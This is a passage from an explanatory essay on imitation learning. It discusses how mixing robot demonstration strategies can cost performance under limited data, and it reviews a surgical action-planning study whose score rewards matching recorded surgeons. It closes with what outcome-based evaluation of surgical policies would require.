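Suppose two strategies are equally good for people and equally easy for a robot. The robot succeeds 90% of the time after 100 demonstrations of either one, and 80% of the time after 50. An engineer who can collect 100 demonstrations should get them all from one teacher who uses one strategy. With 50 of each, the robot may succeed only 80% of the time, even if it never confuses the two strategies, because it has to learn two skills from the same amount of data.

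This disadvantage would come from limited data, since neither strategy is worse than the other. To check, the engineer could train one robot on each strategy and a third on a mixture. If the first two do equally well and the third does worse, mixing is the problem. The simulations by Luo and colleagues are close to this case. Approaching a cube from one side should be about as good as approaching it from another, yet too many approaches lowered the success rate.

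Conversely, a gain from pooling doesn't show that the teachers' policies were equally good. A mixture might do better than either teacher because their errors cancel out, or because each is better in different situations.

### Scoring a machine by how closely it matches an expert

The chess and robot experiments measured results, such as winning a game or stacking a cube. In surgery, researchers often have only a recording of what a surgeon did. *When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning* (Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2025) used 50 videos of gallbladder removals, 40 for training and 10 for testing. Labels on each frame describe the instrument, its action and its target, such as a grasper pulling back the gallbladder. The programs had to predict these actions up to several seconds ahead.

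The score was mean average precision, which is higher when a program ranks the actions the surgeon actually took above the others. A perfect score is 100:

| Method | 1 second ahead | 5 seconds ahead | 10 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 33.6 | 31.2 | 29.2 |
| Imitation with inverse reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| Reinforcement learning directly on video | 22.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 |
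| Reinforcement learning in a learned simulation | 14.0 | 9.1 | 3.1 |

Imitation scored highest at every distance. Boels and colleagues point out that such a test favours imitation because it penalises valid actions that differ from the recorded one. If surgeons are evenly split between two equally good next steps, a perfect surgeon will match a randomly chosen colleague only half the time. A program that prefers a better step used by one surgeon in ten will match only 10% of the time. Many of the Dutch liver surgeons, who often planned different operations for the same patient, would do badly on such a test.

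But the scoring problem probably doesn't explain why reinforcement learning did so badly here. The programs that used it were also rewarded for resembling the recorded surgeons, so their training didn't encourage a better operation. Nobody checked whether their wrong predictions were good alternatives or nonsense. Boels and colleagues also mention sparse rewards, a poor representation of the situation and too few videos as possible reasons. The experiment therefore shows which program best predicted what these surgeons did, but not which would operate best.

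Researchers could start by having a second surgeon take the same test. If that surgeon scored 35, a program that scored 29 would be close to human agreement, but if the surgeon scored 80, the program would be far below it. Researchers could also ask several surgeons to rate possible next steps, as Waymo's raters did for driving. This would give credit for accepted alternatives, but it would still measure opinion.

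To score outcomes, researchers would first have to decide which results to measure, such as injuries, bleeding and the length of the operation, and how to weight them. They would need those results for every patient and a way to estimate what would have happened if the surgeon had acted differently. The score would also have to cover the rest of the operation, since later actions can change the effect of earlier ones.

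It would also take many operations. If a serious complication occurs in 1% of patients and a new policy halves that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simulator could provide that many operations safely, but the results would apply to patients only if simulated tissue tears and bleeds as real tissue does. Researchers would have to check that against real surgery.
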